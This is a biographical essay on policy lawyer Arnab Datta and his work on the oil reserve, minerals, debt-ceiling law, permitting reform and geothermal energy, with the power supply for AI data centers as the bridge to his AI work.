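# Arnab Datta: from law and economic policy to infrastructure for AI

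## Training, posts and the two think tanks

Arnab Datta is a lawyer in Washington, DC, who designs and promotes federal policy on energy, infrastructure and industry. He works at both Employ America, a think tank that campaigns for full employment, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that works on science and technology. Most of his proposals are industrial policy, meaning government action to build up particular industries through loans, purchases, tax credits or rules. They have covered the government's emergency oil stockpile, critical minerals, environmental permits and geothermal power. Since 2024 he has also written about how the United States could power and secure very large data centers for artificial intelligence. He trained in business, foreign affairs and law, and worked on oil, power plants and permits before he turned to AI.

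### Education and early jobs

Datta comes from Calgary, the business center of Canada's oil industry, and earned a Bachelor of Commerce at the university there. He then earned a Master of Science in Foreign Service from Georgetown University and a Juris Doctor, the standard US law degree, from George Washington University. Employ America's profile *Arnab Datta* lists all three degrees. *Arnab Datta*, a speaker's page from the climate interview program Climate One, runs the two graduate degrees together and could easily be read as placing both at George Washington. Both of his employers place the master's at Georgetown.

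Only Datta's law school years have firm dates. He was a George Washington Scholar at George Washington University's law school and worked on the university's law review, which is run by students who choose which articles by professors and practicing lawyers to publish. The George Washington Law Review (2019) lists him as an ordinary member for 2018–2019, and the following year's masthead, The George Washington Law Review's *Board of Editors* (2019), lists him as one of seven articles editors. He therefore probably graduated in 2020.

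The November 2019 issue was the review's annual issue on administrative law, the rules on what federal agencies may do and how they must do it. One of its articles traced who controlled national financial policy between 1787 and 1867. Datta's later proposals mostly depend on questions of administrative law, namely whether a statute already lets an agency act and what procedure the agency has to follow. The Institute for Progress lists the law review among the publications that have carried his writing. Neither the November 2019 issue nor the July 2020 one, The George Washington Law Review (2020), has an article under his name, so his contribution must have appeared in another issue or online.

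Before joining the think tanks, Datta worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, for Senator Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, and for the law firm Crowell & Moring. Climate One describes the two Senate jobs as a clerkship and a fellowship, which are usually short and junior positions, and says he has also been a teacher and a speechwriter. His published biographies give no dates for these jobs, some of which may have overlapped with his studies.

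### Two posts at once

Datta took the post at IFP, a technology think tank, while staying at Employ America, which focuses on jobs, and he has kept both positions.

Datta began at Employ America as senior counsel. He was working on oil policy there by February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. In *How to Calm Oil Markets*, a Statecraft interview by a colleague at the Institute for Progress (IFP), he recalls spending that weekend on a memo for the White House. His first publication listed by IFP is a paper on environmental review from September 13, 2022, but he may not have been appointed by then, since think tanks also publish outside authors. His appointment has no public date. The best evidence is an older IFP profile, whose newest entry is from December 2023. It introduces him as both IFP's director of infrastructure policy and senior counsel at Employ America, so he had become director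 by 2024 at the latest, and probably well before.

Employ America later promoted him to managing director of policy implementation, a title he still holds. His title at IFP has changed too. The Institute for Progress' *Infrastructure* page, which lists publications up to April 2025, still showed Datta at the head of the research team. Will Poff-Webster, a former counsel to Senator Brian Schatz, seems to have become director since then. Mass Transit's *Will Poff-Webster* describes him as IFP's director of infrastructure policy. The policy journal American Affairs' newer author note, *Arnab Datta*, gives Datta's IFP title as director of policy implementation. *Arnab Datta*, from Energy for Growth Hub, an energy think tank he advises, also says he leads policy implementation at both organizations. Older biographies with the infrastructure title remain online.

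Employ America describes Datta's job, "policy implementation", as overseeing the policy and legal analysis behind everything the group advocates. Its examples are drafting a bill for a US Industrial Finance Corporation and working out how a Strategic Resilience Reserve, a proposed public reserve, could act as a market maker by standing ready to buy and sell. If an economist wants the government to do something about a shortage, Datta finds out whether an agency has the legal power to do it, and then writes the rule, contract or bill.

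### Employ America

Employ America started in 2019, out of a dispute over why the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis had been so slow. Its founders blamed economic policy, while a common explanation was that workers lacked skills or used drugs. In Employ America's *Our Purpose*, the founders argue that a weak government response held down employment and wages for most of the 2010s, and that the damage outlasted the slump because businesses closed and investment fell. Their goal is full employment, which the Hewlett Foundation's grant notice *Employ America* defines as a state in which jobs and wages are abundant and growing, and workers gain bargaining power because employers have to compete for them.

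The first money came through Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which recommended two grants totaling $300,000 to launch Employ America and fund a six-month pilot under its first leader, Sam Bell. Open Philanthropy's staff had some doubts, because the labor market had improved and they had become less confident about what monetary policy should do in the short term, but they thought the research was worth supporting at least through the next recession. In April 2024, the Hewlett Foundation gave $500,000 for general operating costs over two years. Skanda Amarnath, who joined as research director in April 2019, according to Employ America, now runs the organization.

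Employ America's first subject was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The group campaigned for jobs, and it came to write about oil wells largely because of the inflation that followed the pandemic. Many economists held that unemployment was too low and would have to rise before prices could settle. Employ America answered that particular shortages, such as those of semiconductors, housing and port capacity, were pushing prices up. If that is right, shortages also threaten jobs, because a central bank may respond to rising prices by raising interest rates until people lose their work. Investment in chips, oil or electricity is then a way to protect employment.

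Inflation fell in 2023 and 2024 while employment stayed strong. This fits Employ America's argument better than the prediction that unemployment had to rise, but it doesn't show how much any single supply measure contributed. The group also claims some influence over the Federal Reserve's 2019 interest rate cuts and the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor factories. Those claims deserve some skepticism because they rest on the group's own account.

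Legal work is a regular part of how Employ America operates, so the macroeconomic think tank needs a lawyer working closely with its economists. The group says its staff start with economic data, including the flaws in how statisticians construct it, and then work through scenarios that look unlikely but would do great harm. They next ask whether existing law permits a remedy and whether the remedy could win broad support, and they take the result to journalists and officials.

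### The Institute for Progress

In *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, Fist (2025) described IFP to a House subcommittee as a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organization focused on innovation policy. Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded it and lead it together. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Caleb Watney*, Watney previously worked at the Mercatus Center and the R Street Institute, both free-market organizations, and then at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to centrist Democrats.

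The Institute for Progress' staff work in five areas: how science is organized and funded, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure, and emerging technology, which includes AI. According to its *Team* page, they choose issues by asking whether success would matter, whether progress is possible now, and whether many other people are already working on them. They also brief congressional staff and give technical help to federal agencies, and they say they try not to measure themselves by the number of papers they publish.

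Datta's old program at the Institute for Progress (IFP), infrastructure, started from the premise that unless building gets easier, much of the public money spent on it will be lost to delays. Construction productivity in the United States has fallen over the past fifty years, IFP points out, while three recent laws on infrastructure, climate and semiconductors were to put more than $1.5 trillion of public money into building over a decade. Employ America starts instead from employment and prices, but the two approaches lead to many of the same projects. In October 2023 the organizations began a joint series on geothermal energy, *Hot Rocks*. They also share an interest in the law. IFP says one theme of all its programs is a better understanding of the legal authorities that let the executive branch act flexibly, which is close to Datta's specialty.

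The Institute for Progress (IFP) is funded by foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the Smith Richardson Foundation. Most of the money is not tied to particular projects, and IFP does not accept donations from corporations or foreign governments. That rule is relevant to Datta's later work, since faster permits and cheaper finance for data centers would benefit AI companies directly. IFP still has funders with views of their own. Open Philanthropy, which has supported both of Datta's employers, has also been one of the main funders of research on the risks of advanced AI.

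### The co-authors

Datta usually writes with co-authors, who tend to bring the economics or the engineering. Amarnath, the most constant of them, also has a law degree, from Columbia, but made his career in markets. Employ America's *Skanda Amarnath* lists him as an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and then a market economist and strategist at the investment firm MKP Capital Management. In their campaign over the oil reserve, Amarnath followed rig counts and company filings and noticed in 2021 that producers were investing less than they once would have at such prices, while Datta worked through the statute that governs the reserve.

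Alex Williams, a colleague at Employ America, helped Datta and Amarnath turn their White House memo into a public proposal. Amarnath told Statecraft that Williams helped them consider the strongest objections that climate activists, who had little wish to help oil companies, might raise. Daleep Singh, an economist who served as a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, joined Datta in extending the oil reserve idea to minerals. They set out the idea in the *Financial Times*, and Employ America says it first proposed a Strategic Resilience Reserve with Singh in February 2024.

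Tim Fist is Datta's partner on AI, and his background is the most technical of the four. He worked as a machine learning engineer and became head of product at Eliiza, a machine learning consultancy, then head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, which develops AI hardware. ITIF's *Tim Fist*, a speaker's biography from another Washington think tank, adds that he has written code now running on a satellite and is a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, studying the security of AI chips. He began his policy work at the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank where he is still an adjunct fellow. He joined IFP as a senior technology fellow and is now its director of emerging technology policy. He also mentors in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. MATS's *Timothy Fist* lists his interests as AI compute and "differential technological development", the idea that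 societies should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

In June 2024 the Institute for Progress (IFP) began a series called *Compute in America*, and in February 2025 it published a policy playbook on how to build "gigawatt-scale AI clusters" quickly in the United States. IFP's *Tim Fist* page lists the playbook among his work. The terms in these titles recur in everything Fist and Datta have written together. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. A cluster is a group of linked computers that work on one task, such as training a model, and it may span several data centers. A gigawatt is a billion watts, a little less than the output of one large nuclear reactor. A cluster that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. A developer who wants to build on that scale needs the equivalent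 of a new power station, and permission to connect to it, before the chips are of any use.

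## Using powers the government already has: emergency lending, oil and minerals

Datta was already basing his proposals on agencies' existing legal powers years before he wrote about data centers. This avoids waiting for a new law, but officials often doubt that they have the power. In a 2024 ChinaTalk interview, *Fixing Critical Minerals in America*, Datta says agencies often tell the White House that an idea is unlawful when they only mean that they do things differently now. He thinks the laws on spending and contracts set limits but rarely rule anything out, so a careful lawyer can usually draft something that fits.

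An agency can rewrite a rule that stands in the way if the rule is its own regulation, but only Congress can rewrite a statute.

### Emergency lending and the CARES Act

Datta first applied this approach to the Federal Reserve, while at Employ America. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the central bank lend in emergencies to borrowers it normally doesn't serve. The CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, set aside $454 billion to support such lending to businesses, states and cities. But the Fed charged a "penalty rate", which is higher than borrowers would pay in normal times, and only two borrowers, Illinois and New York's transit authority, used its program for local governments. Amarnath, Williams and Datta attributed even those loans to quirks of Illinois's legislative calendar and of the Fed's pricing formula, which happened to favor the transit authority.

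The three authors then traced where the penalty rate came from. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Fed to write procedures for emergency lending. The Fed's draft of December 2013 had no penalty rate. The requirement appeared only in the final rule of November 2015, long after the public comment period had closed. The Fed described it as existing practice, but in 2008 it had lent $29 billion to help rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns at its ordinary discount rate. That rate was then at most a quarter of a percentage point above the Fed's overnight benchmark. Amarnath and colleagues concluded that the Fed could remove the requirement because it had imposed it on itself.

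They conceded that penalty rates can make sense for banks, which might take more risks if they expected cheap rescues. But they argued that cities are different, because hardly any would borrow too much in the hope that a pandemic would let them refinance. They also acknowledged that the law exempts lending procedures from the usual duty to consult the public. The Fed's process was therefore a reason to reconsider the rule but did not make it illegal.

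A second dispute began when Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin asked the Fed to return unused CARES Act money. A post that Employ America lists among Datta's work argued that Mnuchin's plan for the money would violate the act. It urged Fed chair Jerome Powell to reconsider the transfer, or at least to make clear that the money could go only to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury uses to steady currencies. The dispute ended when Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service, took back $429 billion and barred the Treasury from using that fund to reopen the main lending programs.

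### The debt ceiling

In 2023 Datta's circle took up the debt limit, the cap Congress sets on Treasury borrowing. The government had reached the limit in January, and by May the Treasury was warning that it might be unable to pay all its bills as soon as June 1. Some politicians and journalists held that the 14th Amendment, which protects the validity of the public debt, allowed President Biden to ignore the limit. Employ America's *14th Amendment, Debt Ceiling & Perpetual Bonds* treats the amendment as a constraint that obliges the Treasury to use every lawful means of avoiding default, and rejects the idea that it is a "hidden power".

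The post proposes such a means, based on an ordinary statute. The laws on Treasury bills and notes set a deadline for repaying the principal, but the law on bonds does not. The Treasury could therefore sell perpetual bonds, which pay interest forever, and these would not count toward the limit because they have no face value. The idea was not new, as Congressional Research Service's *Consol-Type Perpetual Bonds and the Debt Limit* cites a 2013 article on such bonds. Datta's part in the post is uncertain. Employ America lists it among his work, but a copy on the economics blog Angry Bear, *14th Amendment, Debt Ceiling & Perpetual Bonds*, credits only Amarnath.

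In a later legal paper, *Prioritization Isn’t Just an Economic Catastrophe, It’s a Constitutional Crisis*, Datta and Amarnath (2023) criticized the Treasury's reported fallback plan to pay bondholders first and delay other payments. The Supreme Court had struck down the line-item veto because it let a president cancel part of a law after its passage. Datta and Amarnath argued that skipping a Social Security payment would do the same, because beneficiaries "shall" receive it under the statute and a president cannot make the payment optional.

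One reply is that Congress implicitly let the president choose whom to pay when it created the debt limit. Against this, Datta and Amarnath cited *West Virginia v. EPA*, a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court was reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague text. They added that Congress must choose whom to pay and may not delegate that choice. But the Treasury's critics could have cited the same case against perpetual bonds, because a gap in the bond statute is also a weak basis for escaping a limit that Congress set on purpose. Congress suspended the limit in June 2023, so no court ruled on either argument.

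### A one-word change to the oil reserve's rules

The oil campaign was the fullest test of the method. The Department of Energy keeps the emergency oil stockpile, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR), in salt caverns along the Gulf Coast. Oil prices soared when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but American producers hardly increased drilling. A new shale well takes nine to twelve months to deliver oil, and the price may have collapsed by then. Many producers had gone bankrupt after drilling into a price collapse in the previous decade, and shareholders now wanted profits before growth.

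In *The Biden Administration Has The Power*, Williams, Datta and Amarnath (2022) proposed on March 10 that the Strategic Petroleum Reserve lend out oil at once and take back a larger amount 9 to 24 months later. Oil for immediate delivery then cost over 30% more than oil for delivery in a year, so the government could relieve the shortage and still profit. It could also require that the returned barrels come from newly drilled wells, guaranteeing producers a customer. The three also wanted to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund to help finance the drilling, and the Defense Production Act to ease shortages of supplies such as steel pipe.

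The administration released 180 million barrels that year, mostly to bring prices down, and in the spring it said it would change how it bought replacements. The department's own regulation was an obstacle because it said the department "shall" use a market index to price oil for the reserve, so a producer who signed a contract would learn the price only at delivery. In July 2022 the department proposed changing "shall" to "may", and it adopted the change that autumn. It could then sign fixed-price forward contracts, which are agreements to buy at a later date for a price set at signing. According to Employ America, the White House promised on October 18 to buy when the benchmark US price was at or below about $67 to $72 a barrel.

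Employ America had also asked for put options. The buyer of a put option pays a fee, called a premium, for the right, but not the duty, to sell something at a set price. The table shows what a producer would earn per barrel under each contract, using illustrative numbers and a premium of $4.

| Market price at delivery | Index-priced contract | $70 fixed-price forward | $70 put option, after the premium |
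|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $70 | $66 |
| $90 | $90 | $70 | $86 |

Suppose the oil costs $60 a barrel to produce. Under the index contract, the producer loses $10 a barrel if the price falls to $50. The forward and the put both prevent that loss, but with the forward, the producer also gives up the gain if the price rises to $90. With the put, the producer can sell on the open market instead of to the government. Employ America therefore expected puts to appeal to companies that had little debt and wanted to profit from high prices. Indebted companies were more likely to accept forwards, since their banks often required them to fix prices in advance.

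*Contingent Supply* (Datta, Amarnath and Williams, 2022) sets out how the department could sell the puts without simply giving money to oil companies. Each company would first show how much extra, uninsured oil it would produce if it had the puts. The department would rank companies by their number of extra barrels and by the ratio of extra to insured barrels, so that small producers had a chance too. The finalists would then bid on the premium. In the paper's example, 18 companies compete for puts on 5 million barrels at $65. All the puts sell at a premium of $4, even to companies that bid $5.

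The first stage is the weak point of this design, because every company has a reason to describe wells it already planned as new. Datta and colleagues wanted companies to submit their earlier investment plans, certify that the plans were accurate and accept outside audits. This would catch crude cheating, but the department would still have to guess what a company would have done without the option.

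### What the government bought

For its first purchase, in December 2022, the department asked for offers on 3 million barrels, but the bids came in roughly $10 to $20 above the market price and it bought nothing. Datta told Statecraft that the terms were at fault, since sellers had to hold their offers open for two weeks and added a margin in case prices rose in that time. He thought the failure was cheap and worth learning from, because the government had spent no money on oil.

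Officials were more cautious. In March 2023 the oil price stayed in the promised buying range for two weeks, but the Energy Department bought none. Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm said it would be hard to take advantage of low prices that year. Datta and Amarnath sharply and publicly criticized the department. In May it began a new kind of solicitation, which led to its first fixed-price forward purchase.

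Employ America counted 6.2 million barrels bought in the summer of 2023 and another 2.7 million for delivery in January 2024. Together these purchases replaced about 5% of the 180 million barrels released. In October 2023 the department offered to buy up to 3 million barrels a month, at $79 or less, until at least the following May. Employ America called this a rolling put option because producers could choose whether to sell to the government, though the offer covered little oil.

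The government adopted the fixed-price contracts and a public price range, but not the put auction, the drilling loans from the Exchange Stabilization Fund or the requirement that oil come from new wells. Datta told ChinaTalk that the solicitations were all for sour crude, which contains more sulfur, because that was what the reserve had room for. But shale wells, which can respond fastest, produce sweet crude.

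Employ America probably had some influence on the rule, which closely matches what the group had asked for. Datta and Amarnath say that White House staff invited their ideas, told them the proposal was gaining ground and later put one official, the economist Neale Mahoney, in charge of the matter. They also say they submitted the only public comment on the rule. Nearly all of this comes from their own account, and the department had announced an oil exchange in late 2021, so officials were already interested in using the reserve.

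The effect on drilling is harder to show. Amarnath and Datta have pointed out that planned investment more than tripled in the months after the announcement, even as prices fell. But in the same period Western governments capped the price of Russian oil and OPEC oil producers cut output, and Amarnath told Statecraft that both deserve some of the credit.

### Objections to the oil plan

With either a forward or a put, taxpayers lose money if the price of oil collapses. Employ America argued that the reserve was unusually well placed to bear that risk because it could store the oil and had just earned billions by selling at high prices. The 2022 releases raised just over $17 billion, but that December Congress spent most of it elsewhere, leaving $4.7 billion. Datta and colleagues had sketched a put program covering 240 million barrels at prices from $40 to $80. If oil fell below $40 and every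 producer sold, a program of that size could have cost $14.4 billion, which the reserve could have paid in October 2022 but not in January 2023.

The reserve's storage sites limit how quickly the government can fill it. In theory the reserve can take in 685,000 barrels a day, so 240 million barrels would need almost a year of uninterrupted deliveries. In practice a site cannot receive and release oil at the same time, sweet and sour crude must stay apart, and several caverns were due for repairs. Datta proposed separating payment from delivery. The department could fix the price in advance and choose the delivery date later, within a window of three to six months. This would deal with delays but would not add storage space, and sellers would charge a little more for the inconvenience.

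Producers could already insure themselves on the futures market, and many did because their lenders insisted, which raises the question of why they needed the government. Williams and colleagues argued that standard contracts were a poor fit for the uncertain output of a new well, and that private insurance against a crash was expensive. The pilot's high bids support the wider point that producers will charge heavily for risk when the terms are bad.

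The hardest objection concerns climate change, because the plan was meant to raise oil production. Williams and colleagues replied that price swings slow the move away from oil, since very high prices cause inflation and turn voters against climate policy, while very low prices make electric cars less attractive. This argument supports a price floor better than it supports extra drilling, because more oil lowers prices, which by their own reasoning helps gasoline cars. They saw this problem and suggested an end date for the drilling loans and ways to stop prices from falling too far, but the government adopted only the purchasing side of the plan.

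The reserve came back into use in 2026, after war broke out in Iran. Members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels, including 172 million from the United States. Posts that Employ America lists under Datta's name called this the most significant step toward stable energy markets since the war began, although it was small compared with the loss of production. The Department of Energy offered the oil as an exchange, the tool that Datta and his co-authors had put first in March 2022.

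### From oil to minerals

The Strategic Resilience Reserve that Datta and Daleep Singh proposed in 2024 would do for minerals such as lithium and copper what Employ America wanted the oil reserve to do for crude. Mining has the same problem as shale, but worse, because a mine can take years to produce anything. Datta estimates that China refines as much as 90% of some minerals, and it can flood the market until foreign competitors fail. He told Statecraft that the price of spodumene, a lithium ore, had dropped from $6,000 to $800 a ton.

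Even a mine with a guaranteed customer is exposed to falling prices. Datta gave ChinaTalk the example of a lithium producer in Quebec with an offtake agreement, under which Tesla has promised to buy future output for its factory in Texas. The price in such contracts normally follows an index that moves with supply in China. A glut there lowers the Quebec mine's revenue, even though none of its lithium goes to China.

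Datta and Singh modeled their reserve on the Federal Reserve, which tries to prevent financial crises and steps in when they happen anyway. To prevent shortages, the reserve would offer forward contracts and put options so that companies kept investing. If prices crashed, it would act as buyer of last resort to keep sound mines open until prices recovered. Datta thinks a stockpile is useful but not enough, because producers also need a transparent market outside China where they can insure against falling prices. The tools would have to vary by mineral. He says lithium could have a standard benchmark price, but graphite comes in too many forms for one.

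Datta thinks finance can help rebuild industry in minerals markets, and he has also argued in American Affairs that finance can play this role. The United States is good at building financial markets, and in his view it should use that skill where another government already controls prices. The risk is that China can keep prices low for longer than the reserve can afford to keep buying. The reserve, as buyer of last resort, would then own a large stock of minerals worth much less than it paid.

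Datta suggested that, under existing law, the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office could fund a company to trade with producers, but he called that an imperfect version of the plan and wanted Congress to create a permanent office with expert staff. The Critical Materials Future Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2024, would have authorized $750 million for a pilot that could use forwards and options to support at least three domestic processing projects. The SECURE Minerals Act goes further and would establish the Strategic Resilience Reserve itself. Senators Todd Young and Jeanne Shaheen and Representatives Rob Wittman and John Moolenaar were promoting it when Employ America endorsed it. The bill had support from both parties and in both chambers but had not yet passed.

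## The cost of uncertainty: permitting and geothermal energy

The plans for oil and minerals dealt with the risk of falling prices, which traders can estimate and insure against. A company building a new kind of power plant also faces unknowns that nobody can estimate, such as how many years a permit will take or whether an untested design will cost far more than its engineers expect. In their 2025 data center playbook for the Institute for Progress, Tim Fist and Datta use the term "cost of uncertainty" for the extra return investors demand, or the investment they withhold, because they can't estimate a project's delays and costs.

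Ordinary risk is easier to handle because it can be measured from past records. A bank lending to a wind farm can look up how often turbines break down and set its interest rate accordingly. The first commercial reactor of a new design has no such record. Fist and Datta argue that investors in this situation raise their "hurdle rate", the lowest return they will accept, well above what financial models would suggest, or decline to invest.

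Suppose a plant costs $1 billion to build, uses no fuel and sells electricity for 20 years. Investors who want 8% a year need about $102 million of income annually. If they want 15%, they need about $160 million, so the plant's power has to sell for 57% more. Waiting three extra years for that income also reduces its value today by about a fifth at 8%, and by about a third at 15%.

### Why a promise to buy power may not be enough

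Energy projects normally combine equity, debt and an offtake agreement. Equity investors own a share of the project and are paid last, so they bear the most risk. Lenders provide most of the money but want predictable income. That income comes from the buyer under the offtake agreement, which for electricity is usually a power purchase agreement.

Each party wants the others to commit before it does. Lenders want a buyer and equity investors who will absorb the first losses, while the buyer wants evidence that somebody will pay for the plant. The parties usually reach a deal on a solar farm, but with a new technology everyone tries to shift the unknown costs to someone else. Utilities have to justify their spending to regulators, so they demand harsh terms from the developer, which put off investors. Banks that invest in exchange for tax credits have little reason to help, since they can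 earn credits from an ordinary solar project.

Fist and Datta's main example is NuScale, the first company to win US approval for a small modular reactor design. It had an agreement with a group of utilities in Utah at $59 per megawatt-hour, covering 26% of the planned output. (The IFP report mistakenly gives the price per kilowatt-hour.) Then materials prices and interest rates rose, and NuScale asked for $89 per megawatt-hour and a commitment to 80% of the output. The utilities refused, and the project collapsed in 2023.

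The agreement guaranteed NuScale some income, but not that the income would cover the cost of building. Fist and Datta conclude that the government should reduce this kind of uncertainty through regulation or finance, or take on part of it. The example supports the argument about finance much better than the one about regulation, because NuScale already had approval for its design and faster permits would not have lowered interest rates. The utilities may also have been right that $89 was too much to pay.

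Developers usually reduce uncertainty in stages, building a small pilot, then a first commercial plant, then cheaper copies. This limits the loss at each stage, but it is slow. Fist and Datta want technology companies to speed up the process by investing before a plant exists. They point to Amazon, which put $500 million into the reactor company X-energy and also agreed to buy power. They estimate that electricity is only about 5% of the cost of owning an AI data center, so these companies can afford to pay extra for it.

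### Environmental review and the fear of lawsuits

The government itself creates uncertainty through permitting. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they approve or fund a project. The lightest form of review, a categorical exclusion, covers kinds of action that normally have little effect. If the effects are unclear, the agency writes an environmental assessment. If they are likely to be significant, it must write an environmental impact statement, which also compares alternatives to the project.

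Fewer than 1% of federal projects need a full impact statement, according to Atmos, an environmental magazine. But that small share includes many large power plants and transmission lines. The libertarian magazine Reason cites a 2020 government finding that impact statements took an average of 4.5 years to complete and averaged 600 pages.

Datta thinks the fear of lawsuits causes more delay than the review itself. In *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, the law professor Zachary Liscow (2025) writes that NEPA requires a rigorous study but sets no minimum standard for one, and that opponents can sue over a study they consider too thin. An agency therefore never knows when it has done enough, so it is safer to add another chapter. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) cites 2019 research that found longer documents were more likely to be upheld in court but took longer to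 prepare.

Lawsuits can delay projects even when the agency wins. The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors technology, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports these findings and those of a 2025 study by Resources for the Future, an economics research group. That study found that, among wind and solar projects with full impact statements, challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for unchallenged ones.

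Datta's claim is plausible, but the usual statistics can't prove it. Cases that reach an appeals court are likely to be the slowest ones, so 3.9 years is not a good estimate for a typical project. Opponents also tend to sue over large projects in sensitive places, which might have taken longer anyway, so lawsuits may not explain the whole 15-month gap. Neither figure includes delay caused by fear of lawsuits. If officials spend an extra two years making a study safe from challenge and nobody sues, that time isn't counted as litigation delay.

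The Cardinal-Hickory Creek power line, which runs about 100 miles between Iowa and Wisconsin, shows the difficulty. Its review began in 2014, approvals followed in 2019 and 2020, and the builders finished it in 2024. Conservation groups sued because the route crossed a wildlife refuge on the Mississippi. A federal judge blocked the crossing in 2022, an appeals court later threw out that ruling, and a second order briefly delayed the last stretch in 2024. The builders kept working on the rest of the line during the litigation.

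Five or six years passed before the approvals and about four afterward, and the builders would have needed some of those four years anyway. On these dates, review took longer than the lawsuits. Datta could reply that officials took so long because they expected a lawsuit, which the dates alone can't confirm or rule out. The judge's 2022 ruling also relied on the law that protects wildlife refuges, so a change to NEPA might not have allowed the line to go ahead.

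### What the lawsuits protect

Defenders of NEPA suits point to the harm projects did before the law existed. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Progressives need a plan for permitting reform of their own* cites the Kinzua Dam, which broke a treaty and forced 600 Seneca people from their homes. After Congress passed NEPA and the other environmental laws of that period, emissions of nearly every major air pollutant fell, and communities gained ways to resist projects they didn't want. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, prefers hiring more civil servants and choosing better sites, for instance by putting wind and solar together. It calls the campaign for simpler reviews a "Trojan horse" for weakening pollution laws.

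Datta replies that NEPA is procedural. An agency can approve a harmful project as long as it has properly studied the harm, while the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act set limits and still apply. This is a good answer on air pollution, because the Clean Air Act limits emissions. It is a weaker answer for people in the Seneca families' position, who needed the agency to consider other sites for the dam, which is what an impact statement is for, and a court that could make it do so.

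### From a proposed bargain to a law

Datta's first paper on permitting, *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment* (September 2022), presented reform as a way to cut carbon emissions faster, an argument aimed at people who might otherwise defend NEPA. He turned to the politics in the Institute for Progress' *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform* (2023). Democrats wanted transmission lines between regions to carry wind and solar power to distant cities, while Republicans mostly wanted shorter reviews and fewer lawsuits. Datta thought each side could get something it valued by accepting part of the other's plan.

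Congress had already begun to reform permitting in the debt ceiling deal of June 2023. It set deadlines of one year for environmental assessments and two years for environmental impact statements, limited their length, and let agencies adopt one another's categorical exclusions. A deadline does little to help officials who still expect to defend these documents in court, and Datta considered the changes incomplete.

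The Supreme Court then made such lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency for not studying enough of the effects of drilling and refining elsewhere, and the justices unanimously reversed. In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a study should cover and, like Datta, treated NEPA as purely procedural.

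Congress went further in 2026 with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Employ America endorsed when Senators Shelley Moore Capito, Mike Lee, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced it as S. 5653. The senators later put the text into H.R. 2347, a tax bill the House had already passed. The Senate passed the bill by 62 to 33 on November 19, the House accepted the Senate's version on December 1, and President Trump signed it two days later.

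Opponents of a project now have 150 days to sue over its review, instead of up to six years, and can sue only over issues they raised during the public comment period. If a court finds a flaw, it can only send the review back to the agency, and construction can continue in the meantime. In exchange, the bill expanded federal authority over some interstate transmission lines and made it harder to revoke permits, which renewable energy companies wanted (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*).

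That is close to the trade Datta had proposed in 2023, though it would be hard to show that he caused it. The four senators had negotiated for years, and oil companies, renewable developers and unions lobbied for the bill. Most Democrats voted against it. Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports that 46 House Democrats voted in favor, and that some opponents wanted to wait until their party controlled Congress the following year. Environmental groups feared that the administration would keep obstructing wind and solar power despite the law.

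The law makes Datta's reply to NEPA's defenders less convincing because it loosens other environmental laws too. States now need clear and convincing evidence to refuse a project on water quality grounds, and the law shortens the consultations that protect endangered species. In *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, Sambhav Sankar (2026), a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice who once defended agencies in NEPA cases, points out that a court can order a new study but can't stop the project, and that another section mostly prevents the agency from changing the permit. A better study might therefore have no effect on the project.

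BAAJA may eventually allow a proper test of Datta's claim. If fear of lawsuits is the reason reviews are slow, they should get shorter now that a lawsuit can do less damage. Joule Post reports that agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures, so the evidence will take some years. NEPA has also changed in other ways since 2023, which will make it hard to tell which change worked.

### Hot Rocks and the lesson of shale

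Datta applied his arguments about finance and permitting to geothermal energy. Conventional geothermal plants need natural reservoirs of hot water, which are rare. Next-generation plants use heat from rock without such reservoirs. In the most common design, a company drills into hot rock, fractures it, pumps cold water down one well and brings hot water up through others to generate electricity. This provides firm power, available around the clock, without carbon emissions from burning fuel.

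The four parts of the joint *Hot Rocks* series came out between October and December 2023. Datta and Amarnath took shale as their model because geothermal companies use many of the same drilling and fracturing techniques. They argued that public policy had sped up the shale boom, which people often credit to private drillers alone.

The history of shale gas supports this argument. From the 1970s the Department of Energy paid for research and test wells in shale. Congress let producers charge more for gas that was hard to extract, and in 1980 added a tax credit for it. In 2005 Congress created categorical exclusions for some oil and gas drilling on federal land. The early help came well before shale was profitable on a large scale, when private investors would have had the most trouble estimating the return.

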